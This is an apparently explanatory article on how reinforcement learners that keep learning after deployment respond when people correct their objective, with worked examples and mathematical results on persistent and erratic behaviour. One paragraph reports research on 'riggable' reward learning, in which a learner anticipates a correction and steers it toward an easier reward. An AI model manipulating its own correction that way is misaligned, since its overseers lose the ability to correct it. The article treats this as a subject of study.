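# Behavioral instability while a deployed learner adapts to a corrected objective

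## What changes, and what does not, when the objective is corrected

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters to increase its total future reward. Most systems trained this way stop learning when they go into service, but a few continue. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor uses live user feedback to release new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. A deployed learner is a system in real use whose parameters still change with experience or feedback, and its objective is the signal it is trained to increase.

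A correction is a deliberate change to a deployed learner's objective, made by the people responsible for the learner because the old objective was wrong or has gone out of date. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons a developer might want to change a system's goal: the developer made a mistake in writing it, the system generalized wrongly from a well-written goal, or the developer's preferences changed. A mistake or a changed preference calls for a new objective, but misgeneralization does not, because the original objective was right.

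A deployed learner's behavior takes time to change after its objective is corrected. The transition period lasts from the correction until behavior under the new objective is good and steady. During this period, the learner can cause harm that neither its old behavior nor the behavior it eventually settles into would have caused.

### A delivery robot on its first day

A hypothetical delivery robot drives on sidewalks. Its reward combines a bonus for arriving, a small deduction for every second of travel, and a penalty for collisions. Over several months, it has learned to deliver quickly, partly by passing within a hand's breadth of pedestrians. After complaints, the operator adds a penalty for near misses, and the robot keeps driving and learning under the new reward.

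The terms of this reward are common. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, found arrival rewards, collision penalties and penalties for uncomfortable closeness in every work it covered. In *EmoBipedNav* (2025), a study of walking robots, raising the penalty for entering people's discomfort zones from 0.1 to 0.6 made such events rarer and trips longer. The operator can therefore expect the robot to eventually become slower and intrude on people less often. Its behavior on Monday is harder to predict, because the operator has changed only the rule that computes the reward, and everything else in the robot is as it was at 8:59.

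The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reward is not one of its inputs, so the learner treats the first pedestrian after the nine o'clock correction the same way as the last one before it.

Behind the policy sits a value estimate, also called a critic: a prediction of the future reward that follows a situation or action. A textbook method called Q-learning updates this estimate after every action by the rule

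Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) notes that the rule works well while the reward stays the same but poorly when it changes.

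An example with invented numbers shows why. A pedestrian blocks half the sidewalk, and the robot's estimate is 8 for squeezing past and 6 for waiting. A near miss now carries a penalty of 5, so the correct value for squeezing past has dropped to 3, but the robot's estimate is still 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate after n near misses is 3 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 6 at n = 5. Five people therefore have a close call before waiting becomes the top choice in that one situation. A learning rate of 0.5 would reduce that to one, but it would also let a single faulty sensor reading overturn a good estimate. The estimates for earlier points on the route lag further still, because the term γ max Q(s′,a′) builds each of them on other estimates that are also out of date.

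That calculation assumes that the robot learns only from its latest experience. Many learners also keep training on past experience stored in a replay buffer. In the simulated-robot experiments in *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the buffer holds a million steps. At ten decisions a second, the delivery robot would need about 28 hours to refill a buffer of that size, and until then some of the near misses it trains on would still carry the old, unpenalized reward. Its estimate for squeezing past settles near the average of the old and new records, which drops below 6 only when two fifths of the records are new, after about 11 hours. If the robot meets such a pedestrian six times an hour, the number of near misses rises from five to about 67.

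Recomputing the stored rewards remedies this, at least where the records contain what the new reward needs (here, the distance to the nearest person). *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning a reward from human feedback, does this for all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, which stabilized learning in its experiments. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) does the same for a robot that moves among people. Emptying the buffer is cruder because it also discards what the robot has learned about open streets, most of which is still true. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses how much old data to use for each pair of situation and action. It adds older data step by step and stops when the estimates no longer agree within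 their margins of error. If at most a fraction ε of the entries changes between periods of H observations each, the long-run average shortfall from the best policy is of the order of √(ε/H), up to logarithmic factors and provided that ε is at most two divided by the number of situations. The proof assumes that data keep arriving on every situation and action, but a robot collects data only on what it encounters along its own route.

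The optimizer also retains a trace of the old objective. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of recent gradients, the directions in which training has been moving the network, and use them to compute the next update. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) showed that averages from an earlier problem can contaminate later updates, and that resetting them improved scores on Atari games. In those experiments, the problem changed because the learner's own targets moved during ordinary training, not because anyone rewrote the reward, so the result applies to a corrected objective only by analogy.

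The robot may also need to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their results. Crossing the street early may be the best response to a crowded sidewalk under the new reward, but if the robot's old estimate for that action is low and it has stopped exploring, it will never find out. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, describe the trade-off in a simplified setting, where the loss in each round is at most about C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ. Here ξ is how far the best solution has moved, λ is the strength of exploration, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The λ that minimizes this bound grows with the square root of ξ, so it doubles when the change is four times as large. More exploration also means that the robot tries more untested maneuvers among pedestrians.

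### Residual behavior, erratic behavior and safety cost

On Monday, the robot misbehaves in two ways. Residual behavior is behavior learned under the old objective that continues after the correction, such as squeezing past people. Erratic behavior serves neither the old objective nor the new one. By mid-afternoon, the robot's estimate for squeezing past may have fallen while its estimates for the alternatives are still poor, so it stops in the roadway, reverses or circles a parked van, which is neither fast nor considerate. Safety cost is the total harm, or number of constraint violations, from both kinds of behavior over the transition period.

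*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines much of what one would want to measure. It rescales performance to run from 0 to 1 and sets a target, for instance 0.9. Time to recover is the time from the change until performance reaches the target after its lowest point, and lowest performance is the minimum of the same curve within a fixed window. For a corrected learner, the curve has to show the score under the new objective, because a robot that has finished adapting scores worse under the old objective than one that has not adapted. Performance can also reach the target and then fall again, so an operator who wants to declare the transition over needs a holding time too, such as three hours above 0.9.

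Safety cost needs to be counted separately from average reward, because a run of quick deliveries can offset a near miss in the average. In its simplest form, safety cost is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, where c_t is 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 if not, and T is the last step of the transition period.

Other authors measure the performance curve differently. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes among its measures the loss of performance before any adaptation and the performance after a single episode of new experience. Wang and colleagues add up the performance lost over the whole dip. Maity and colleagues start measuring before the learner receives its first new observation, which suits a correction because the old policy still controls behavior at that point.

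Wibowo and colleagues applied their measures to three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a grid world with obstacles. At episode 250 of 400, they cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1, cut the bonus for reaching the target from 10 to 1, and raised the penalty for each move from almost nothing to 0.1. Average success rates moved by no more than 0.004 at the change. With further learning, DQN's success rate fell from 0.96 to a low of 0.46 and ended at 0.68, while PPO's fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and ended at 0.62. Both have an average recovery time of 90 episodes, but this average is not very informative because a run that never recovers is counted as 150 episodes, the length of the window, and a run that needs no recovery is counted as zero. Each success rate is also a moving average over 50 episodes, so the true dips were probably deeper.

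The end point of a learning curve may not show any of this. The table compares two hypothetical robots after the same correction. Robot A keeps its old buffer and low learning rate. The operator has emptied robot B's buffer and raised its learning rate and exploration. Scores are percentages of the best possible score under the corrected reward.

| Hours after the correction | 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | Whole day |
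|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A: score | 70 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 82 (mean) |
| Robot B: score | 40 | 70 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 82 (mean) |
| Robot A: near misses | 24 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Robot B: near misses | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| Robot A: stops in the roadway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot B: stops in the roadway | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On Tuesday morning the robots are indistinguishable, and their mean scores for the day match. Robot B recovered in half the time and caused fewer than half the near misses, but its score fell much lower and it blocked traffic 20 times, which the old robot never did. Which transition was safer depends on how one weighs a stop in the roadway against a near miss. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues switched a simulated runner's reward from forward to backward motion after a million steps, two learners differed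 in early recovery but later performed about equally well.

### Neighboring situations

People correct the delivery robot's objective while it is running and learning. There is little direct evidence about learners in this position, and much of what researchers know comes from two related situations.

When developers retrain a model offline and deploy it only once it is ready, users never encounter the half-trained versions, so erratic behavior during retraining harms nobody. Users do encounter any old behavior that survives retraining. Offline retraining is therefore good evidence of how persistent old behavior is, but poor evidence of how much harm instability causes when a model adapts while deployed.

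In the other case, the surroundings change and the objective stays the same. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports on a real scale-model car that kept learning as its handling changed. The car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real world. The paper leaves changes of reward to future research. The size of a change therefore matters, but these figures do not transfer directly to a corrected objective. In the grid world of Wibowo and colleagues, DQN ended at a success rate of 0.91 after the obstacles began to move and 0.68 after the reward changed, while PPO ended at 0.40 and 0.62 respectively. The exact gaps are unreliable because there were only five runs per condition, with wide variation between them. Still, how well a learner adapts to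 changed surroundings is evidently a weak guide to how well it will adapt to a corrected objective.

A learner might also foresee a correction and try to influence it, as a child might ask whichever parent is more likely to give the career advice the child wants. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a reward-learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can push it toward a reward that is easier to earn. They conclude that a process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable.

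### Why deployed learners must expect new goals

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argue against freezing every system before release, which would avoid the transition period. They say most real environments are too complex for any finite training phase to cover, so no policy the learner can reach stays best forever. Where a reliable reward signal remains available after release, the best learner never stops using it.

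A deployed system's world can change through the system's own actions, through outside causes such as seasons and wear, through events that training never covered, and through evolving goals. Evolving goals matter most here. Stakeholders shift their priorities, regulators write new rules, and developers update safety constraints or add capabilities. When a system balances several objectives, both the objectives and their weights can change in ways that nobody foresaw during training. People often impose these changes deliberately, unlike changes caused by seasons or wear.

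The paper's argument is stronger for continual learning in general than for changing goals as a reason for it. The paper does not give evolving goals as the main reason for continual learning in any of its three cases (a code-completion tool, the matching of drivers and riders at Lyft, and robots trained in simulation). At Lyft, the main reason was that every match moves a driver and so changes the next decision.

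Behdin and colleagues also take up the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively before release. They answer that a frozen policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks freezing carries no risk, but it leaves open how much harm a learner does while it adapts. Their practical advice is more relevant to that question. They suggest that operators monitor safety constraints continuously and keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and that developers deliberately perturb the reward before release. Doing this with the delivery robot on a closed course would have given its operator a table like the one above before any pedestrian was at risk.

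## Mathematical results on how long old behavior lasts

The delivery robot kept squeezing past pedestrians because its value estimate was out of date. Many learners would be slow to change their behavior even with a perfect estimate, because they store their policy separately and must retrain it too. For the most common training method, one can calculate how many updates this takes.

### Why a confident policy changes slowly

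A neural network policy usually computes a score θ(a), or logit, for each action a. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ_b e^θ(b)

Policy-gradient methods move the scores in whatever direction raises expected reward fastest. For a single situation in which the learner knows the exact value q(a) of every action, the update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α π(a) [ q(a) − v ]

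where v is the average value under the current policy and α is the learning rate. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace slow adaptation to the factor π(a): an action that the policy rarely picks gains very little, even if it is far better than average.

Suppose there are two actions and the correction swaps their rewards, so that the old action now earns 0 and the new one earns 1. If the policy picks the old action with probability p, then v = 1 − p. The old action's logit falls by αp(1 − p), and the new action's logit rises by the same amount. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999.

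In this example, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. A learner that almost always takes the same action almost always receives the same reward, so it gets little information about which action is better. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) generalizes this to language models, proving that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward barely varies across the model's own answers, even if all the answers are bad. The same holds for PPO.

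Let p be the old action's probability and L = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the gap between the two logits. With α = 1, each update shrinks the gap by 2p(1 − p). Treating the updates as a continuous flow and integrating gives L + sinh L updates for the old action's probability to fall to 0.5, where L is the initial gap. When p starts close to 1, this is roughly 1/(2(1 − p)), so making 1 − p ten times smaller makes the old behavior last about ten times as long.

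*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) studies a faster alternative, the cross-entropy update. This update treats choosing an action as a classification problem in which the correct answer is the action with the highest estimated value. If that action is a, its logit rises by α(1 − π(a)), and the logit of every other action b falls by απ(b). In the two-action example, the gap shrinks by 2p per update, which is close to the maximum when the old action dominates. The return to 0.5 takes (L + 1 − e^(−L))/2 updates.

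| Probability of the old action at the correction | Updates to reach 0.5: policy gradient | Updates to reach 0.5: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 5,009 | 5 |

Counting the policy-gradient updates one by one gives slightly higher numbers for the first three rows (8, 56 and 510). Halving either the learning rate or the difference in reward between the two actions roughly doubles the policy-gradient figures.

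The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard convergence theorem, which states that softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy as the number of updates goes to infinity, provided that the learning rate is at most (1 − γ)³/8. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit is about one eight-millionth. The theorem does not bound how many updates it takes to get close to the best policy.

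### How many updates it takes to undo n updates

Raising the old action's probability from 0.5 to 0.999 takes about 506 policy-gradient updates, the same number as lowering it back to 0.5. Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove a more general result for a wider class of policies. If an action starts with a probability of at least 0.5 and n policy-gradient updates raise it, at least n updates with the opposite values are needed to return it to where it started. By contrast, undoing n cross-entropy updates takes at most 2 + (1/α) ln(1 + 2αn) updates. With α = 1, nine updates are enough to undo a thousand.

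Many training schedules shrink the learning rate over time, which makes old behavior last longer. If the rate falls as one over the square root of time, undoing n policy-gradient updates takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 more. The sum of the step sizes grows as the square root of time, so doubling it takes about four times as many updates in total, the original n plus about 3n more. After 10,000 updates, a learner would need at least 29,601 more to undo them. The guarantee for the cross-entropy update also weakens, rising from 11 updates to about 1,450 in the same case. A constant learning rate does not fully prevent this slowdown, because the effective rate for a situation also falls if the learner encounters that situation less and less often.

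These theorems model a corrected objective as a simple case in which the actions stay the same and their values reverse. The values switch at once, whereas a deployed learner's value estimates lag behind the correction, which adds to the delays calculated here. The theorems also give each logit its own parameter. In a neural network, situations share parameters, so training in one situation may speed up or slow down the change in another. The theorems are therefore a more reliable guide to how persistence grows with confidence than to how long a particular system will take to change.

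Delays can compound when one decision depends on another. Turning into a busy side street may be the delivery robot's best choice only if it then waits for pedestrians. Until it learns to wait, the turn has a lower estimated value than the alternatives, so training makes the policy even less likely to choose it.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes model this as a chain of N situations, each with two actions. In every situation but the last, the value estimate favors the right action only after the policy in the next situation has switched to the right one. The last situation switches after one update. By then, the one before it has received one wrong update, which takes at least one more to undo, so it switches after two at the earliest. The one before that takes at least four, and the minimum keeps doubling along the chain, so policy gradient needs at least 2^(N−1) updates in total. With ten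 situations and a learning rate of 1, that is 512 updates, while the recurrence in the proof for cross-entropy gives fewer than 50.

The two researchers describe the domino setting as a thought experiment. They say that real updates will not flip this way and that the setting requires rewards as large as 2^(N−1). They acknowledge that it makes things look worse than they are, but maintain that slow unlearning is a serious burden in tasks that require long plans.

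Their experiments use a milder chain. An agent walks along a line and can jump off at any point for an immediate reward. Walking to the end is best, and jumping off at the start is worth 80% as much. The agent tends to learn jumping first and then has to unlearn it, beginning at the far end of the line. The researchers tuned each method's learning rate and lengthened the chain, and policy gradient took much longer than cross-entropy to close half the gap between always jumping and the best policy. The experiment supports the claim that unlearning is slow along a chain, but it does not confirm the doubling. It also does not test a correction, because the reward stays the same throughout and the agent goes wrong because of its own early estimates.

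### When there are more than two actions

With more than two actions, a learner can abandon the old behavior without finding the best replacement. Hennes and colleagues show this in matching pennies, where the learner wins if it chooses the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best single action in hindsight. For policy gradient, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but adding a third action that always loses makes it grow in proportion to the number of rounds. After the switch, the logit for heads falls while the logit for the losing action barely moves, so both tails and the losing action become more likely, which would be erratic behavior in a corrected learner.

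A policy can also get stuck for a long time on a second-best action. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) starts with a policy that picks an action worth 0.1 with probability 0.94, one worth 0.9 with probability 0.05, and one worth 1.0 with probability 0.01. Because the middle action is five times as likely as the best one, its logit at first grows more than four times as fast. The policy drifts toward a suboptimal action and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy stayed near a suboptimal action for about 8 million iterations. Neither experiment involves a correction, but a policy trained on an outdated objective could easily start from a similarly bad position.

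The trap arises because actions worse than the current favorite pull the average value down. The favorite then counts as better than average, and its logit grows at nearly full strength, while the best action's tiny probability holds back its own growth. Mei and Osband weight each action's contribution by a factor that depends on how much better than average the action is and how unlikely the policy was to pick it. This suppresses the contributions of bad, rare actions. In the limiting case, the time to escape is at most

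4K / (Δ(1 − p)) × ln( p / π(best) )

where K is the number of actions, p is the probability of the current favorite and Δ is how much more the best action is worth. Escape here means that the best action has caught up with the favorite or that the policy has left the neighborhood of the trap.

The bound still contains 1/(1 − p), so the method removes the trap, but a confident policy still changes slowly. In the two-action example, the method makes almost no difference when p is near 1. Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which their method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. But in their tests with a neural network on images of handwritten digits, it recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient.

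### Why faster updates are not a free remedy

The cross-entropy update can make a policy temporarily worse. Laroche and Tachet des Combes give an example with three actions worth 0.99, 1 and 0, and logits of 10, 0 and 0. One update with a learning rate of 1 lowers the expected value from 0.98996 to 0.98988. The update moves probability from the first action mostly to the second, but it also raises the probability of the worthless third action to about 2.7 times what it was. The loss is tiny here, but it would matter if the third action were steering into traffic. Laroche and Tachet des Combes also prove that a modified update, which lowers all the inferior actions' logits equally, never reduces value when the value estimates are exact.

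Both versions are biased when the estimates are noisy, because they use only the ranking of the actions, not the size of the differences. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 in one attempt out of ten and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The first has twice the average reward, but a learner that compares single samples ranks it lower nine times out of ten. In randomly generated environments with strong chance effects, the two cross-entropy updates performed worst of the five methods that Laroche and Tachet des Combes compared, unless much of the training data came from a separate exploring agent.

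Raising the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient also has limits. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) guarantees low regret with sampled rewards only for learning rates that shrink with the square of the smallest difference in value between actions.

Hedge, an older algorithm, omits the factor π(a) and adds each action's reward directly to its logit. In the matching-pennies game, its regret stays nearly constant however long the game lasts. But this regret is measured against a single fixed action, so a low value doesn't show that Hedge adapts quickly when the rewards change. Hedge never discounts old rewards. Its total for heads grows for the first 40% of the rounds and takes another 40% to cancel, so in a game of 100 rounds it favors tails only after round 80. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative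 Dynamics*, found the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors when they changed the payoffs every 3,000 steps. Hedge adapted quickly at first, but more slowly after each change. By their calculation, the bias from the old payoffs shrinks to a tenth only after nine times as many steps as came before the change.

A limit on the logits, which Hennes and colleagues suggest to avoid numerical errors, would also limit how long old behavior can last. If the gap between two logits can never exceed 7, the old action's probability stays at or below about 0.999, and in the two-action example, Hedge with a learning rate of 1 closes the gap in at most seven updates.

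Hennes and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of Hedge under changing rewards. They reversed the sign of the reward every 330,000 iterations in three card games, without resetting the policy. In all three games, their method came closer to equilibrium than policy gradient did. This test is the closest of these to a corrected objective, although a sign reversal is an extreme correction. Its main limitation is that the opponents were also learning, which most deployed systems do not face to the same degree.

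### Actions that the learner rarely tries

All the counts so far assume the learner has access to the value of every action, but a deployed learner receives a reward only for the actions it takes. If the new action has a probability of 0.001, the learner tries it about once in a thousand attempts, so it rarely receives the corrected reward for it.

In the two-action example, the old action now earns 0, and a simple sampled policy gradient makes no update when the reward is 0. Each try of the new action moves the logits as far as a cross-entropy update would, so four tries lower the old action's probability from 0.999 to below 0.5. The learner needs about 1,160 attempts on average to try the new action four times, and 1,000 of those pass before the first try. The wait varies widely, and about one learner in twenty would still not have tried the new action after 3,000 attempts.

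Most implementations subtract a baseline, a prediction of the reward. If the baseline still predicts the old reward of 1, each repetition of the old action yields 1 less than predicted, which slightly lowers that action's logit. The return to 0.5 then takes about 500 attempts and depends much less on luck. This effect fades once the baseline has adjusted to the lower reward. A learner can therefore quickly detect that its current behavior has become worse, as the delivery robot would after a few penalties, but it is much slower to detect that a neglected alternative has become better.

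*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any learner whose regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds T while rewards stay fixed must have regret of at least the order of T/log T when rewards can change abruptly. Such a learner keeps its regret low under fixed rewards by rarely trying actions that look inferior, so it can miss an improvement in one of them for a long time.

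Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, reset the policy at regular intervals so that every action is equally likely again. For a fixed total amount of change, their bound on regret over T steps grows as T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, halving the bound on average regret per step takes 64 times as many steps. Their algorithm has to keep resetting because it cannot detect when a change happens. An operator who corrects an objective knows when the change happens and could reset the policy once, but the learner would then be as likely to choose any harmful action as any good one.

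Another approach is to give rare actions more weight when they occur. The method of Hennes and colleagues does this when it learns from sampled actions, because it divides by the action's probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this division also makes the updates much noisier. At a probability of 0.001, it multiplies a single observation by 1,000. In a simple ball-catching game with unchanging rewards, the method was less reliable when they left this multiplier unlimited.

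The learner can also train on data that its own policy did not produce, such as demonstrations of the new behavior. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that such data can speed up convergence under certain conditions. In the chain experiments of Laroche and Tachet des Combes, agents without an exploring partner often settled completely on jumping off the chain and stopped updating their policy for states further along it.

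### Entropy bonuses and reference policies

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many policy-gradient methods naturally reduce entropy, because rewarding an action that is already likely concentrates the policy further. Long training on the old objective therefore tends to leave a policy in the low-entropy region, where it changes most slowly. In their experiments, language models trained with entropy-preserving methods were easier to train in new environments. This is encouraging for corrections, although a new environment does not necessarily contradict the old objective.

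An entropy bonus adds τ times the entropy to the objective. In the two-action example, training on the old objective then stops at a logit gap of 1/τ, whereas without the bonus the gap would keep growing. With τ = 0.2, a value that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses in a simulation, the old action's probability levels off at 0.993. After the correction, the bonus helps pull the policy back toward even odds. The old action's probability falls to 0.5 after about 45 updates, compared with 79 from the same starting point without a bonus. The bonus also applies to the new behavior, so the learner keeps choosing the old action about once in 150 attempts for as long as the bonus stays in place.

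PPO limits how much the policy can change in one round of updates. With a typical limit of 20%, an action with probability 0.001 needs at least 35 rounds to reach 0.5, assuming the limit holds exactly. DAPO, a variant of PPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 26 rounds. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format make the upper limit take effect too early, which further holds back unlikely actions.

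A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can make old behavior permanent. Developers often use such a penalty, with weight β, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. If the penalty is the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are two actions, the corrected reward is higher by 1 for the new action, and the reference is the policy from just before the correction, which chose the old action with probability 0.999. With β = 0.1, the old action's probability falls to about 0.04. With β = 0.2, it falls only to 0.87, however long training continues. The new action becomes more likely than the old one only if β is below about 0.145, so an operator who corrects the reward may have to replace the reference policy as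 well.

The same kind of penalty can shorten the persistence of old behavior if it uses a different reference policy. The algorithm in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) raises any probability that gets too close to zero back above a floor, which depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy. A reference that spreads its probability widely keeps every action in use, so the learner keeps observing each action's reward. If the reference is the confident old policy, the floor is close to zero and gives the new action almost no protection.

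## Mathematical results on the price of relearning faster

A higher learning rate, or step size, would prevent most of the delivery robot's near misses with pedestrians, but it would also make the robot's estimates less reliable. A single estimate is enough to calculate how much reliability the robot would lose.

### One estimate at two speeds

Suppose that an action was worth 4 on average and that a correction lowers its worth to 1. An alternative is worth 2 throughout. After each reward r, the learner updates its estimate Q of the old action with a constant step size a:

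Q ← Q + a (r − Q)

After n updates, the expected estimate is 1 + 3(1 − a)ⁿ, which falls below 2 once (1 − a)ⁿ is less than a third. That takes 11 updates at a = 0.1 and 2 at a = 0.5.

The estimate keeps fluctuating after that, because every new reward pulls it up or down. In the long run, its variance V satisfies V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², where σ² is the variance of the reward, so V = σ² × a/(2 − a). The estimate has the same variance as a plain average of 19 rewards at a = 0.1, but of only 3 rewards at a = 0.5. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise is normal, the old action wrongly looks better than the alternative about 1.5% of the time at a = 0.1 and 19% of the time at a = 0.5.

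| Step size | Updates until the ranking flips | Share of the time the ranking is wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% |

These figures assume that successive rewards are independent, that the learner knows the alternative's value exactly, and that it keeps sampling the old action however poor it looks. If the learner has to estimate the alternative's value with the same step size, the error rates rise to about 6% at a step size of 0.1 and 27% at 0.5. If it stops sampling the old action, an estimate that is too low by chance is never corrected.

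### Regret against a moving target

Much of the theory concerns bandit problems, in which a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees only that action's reward. Regret against the best single action is a poor benchmark after a change, as it was for Hedge in the matching-pennies game. If one action earns 1 per round in the first half and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, a learner that sticks with either one throughout has no regret by that measure.

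*Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2024) defines dynamic regret as the gap between the total reward from taking the best action in each round and the learner's total reward. The learner that never changes has a dynamic regret of T/2.

In the step-size example, each wrong choice after the correction adds 1 to regret, so expected regret is the sum of the probabilities of a wrong choice in each round. Suppose a simulator provides the old action's reward in every round, whichever action the learner takes. The learner with a step size of 0.5 then has lower expected regret for about the first 57 rounds and higher expected regret after that. After 500 rounds, its expected regret is about 98, compared with 19 for the slower learner.

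If the rewards never change, the best achievable worst-case dynamic regret over n rounds is of order √(Kn). If the rewards switch so that the T rounds divide into m stretches of equal length, a learner that starts afresh at each switch has regret of order √(KT/m) per stretch, or √(mKT) in total. No learner can improve on this order in the worst case, because each stretch may be a new problem on which earlier experience is useless. Algorithms that have to find the switches themselves can reach the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

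Rewards can also drift, in which case theorists limit their total variation B, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any action's mean reward. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3) on dynamic regret in linear bandits, where the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the action. The proof constructs a difficult case by dividing time into blocks and starting a new problem in each. Within a block, the actions differ so little that the learner can barely tell them apart before the next block begins. Shorter blocks cause more regret but require more variation, so B limits how short they can be. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) shows that, for a learner trying to minimize a changing function, regret grows in proportion to T when B does. If people kept changing an objective at a steady rate, the average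 regret per round might never approach zero.

Restarting at fixed intervals is enough to reach the T^(2/3) rate with a finite set of actions. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) derives a regret bound for restarts every H rounds. When the noise stays at full strength, the bound's main terms are T√(K/H), the regret from relearning after each restart, and HB, the regret from relying on outdated rewards within a block. More frequent restarts raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the two equal gives H = K^(1/3) (T/B)^(2/3) and regret of order K^(1/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3). This choice of H requires knowing B. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) reaches the T^(2/3) rate without knowing B when the learner minimizes a changing function.

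In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which situation comes next, as when a turn takes the delivery robot into another street. Under fixed rewards, regret still grows as √T, multiplied by a factor that increases with the number of situations and actions. Restarting at m − 1 known switches therefore gives regret that grows as √(mT). For limited total variation, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) runs an ordinary Q-learning algorithm between restarts. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) if the designer knows the variation, and as T^(3/4) if a second algorithm has to find a good number of restarts by trial and error. Halving the average regret per step takes 4 times as many steps when regret grows as √T, 8 times as many at T^(2/3), and 16 times as many at T^(3/4).

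### How learners discard old rewards

A sliding window keeps only the latest rewards. The learner averages each action's rewards in the window, adds a bonus for actions with few recent trials, and picks the action with the highest sum. As an action's old rewards drop out of the window, its bonus grows until the learner tries it again. In the step-size example, averaging the latest 19 rewards for the old action gives an estimate as noisy as one with a step size of 0.1. The ranking flips after 13 new rewards, and after 19 the window contains no rewards from before the correction.

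Discounting shrinks the weight of every stored reward by a fixed fraction each round. The constant step size does this too, since a reward that is k updates old has weight a(1 − a)^k. This weight falls quickly but never reaches zero. After 19 updates at a = 0.1, the estimate is still 0.4 too high on average.

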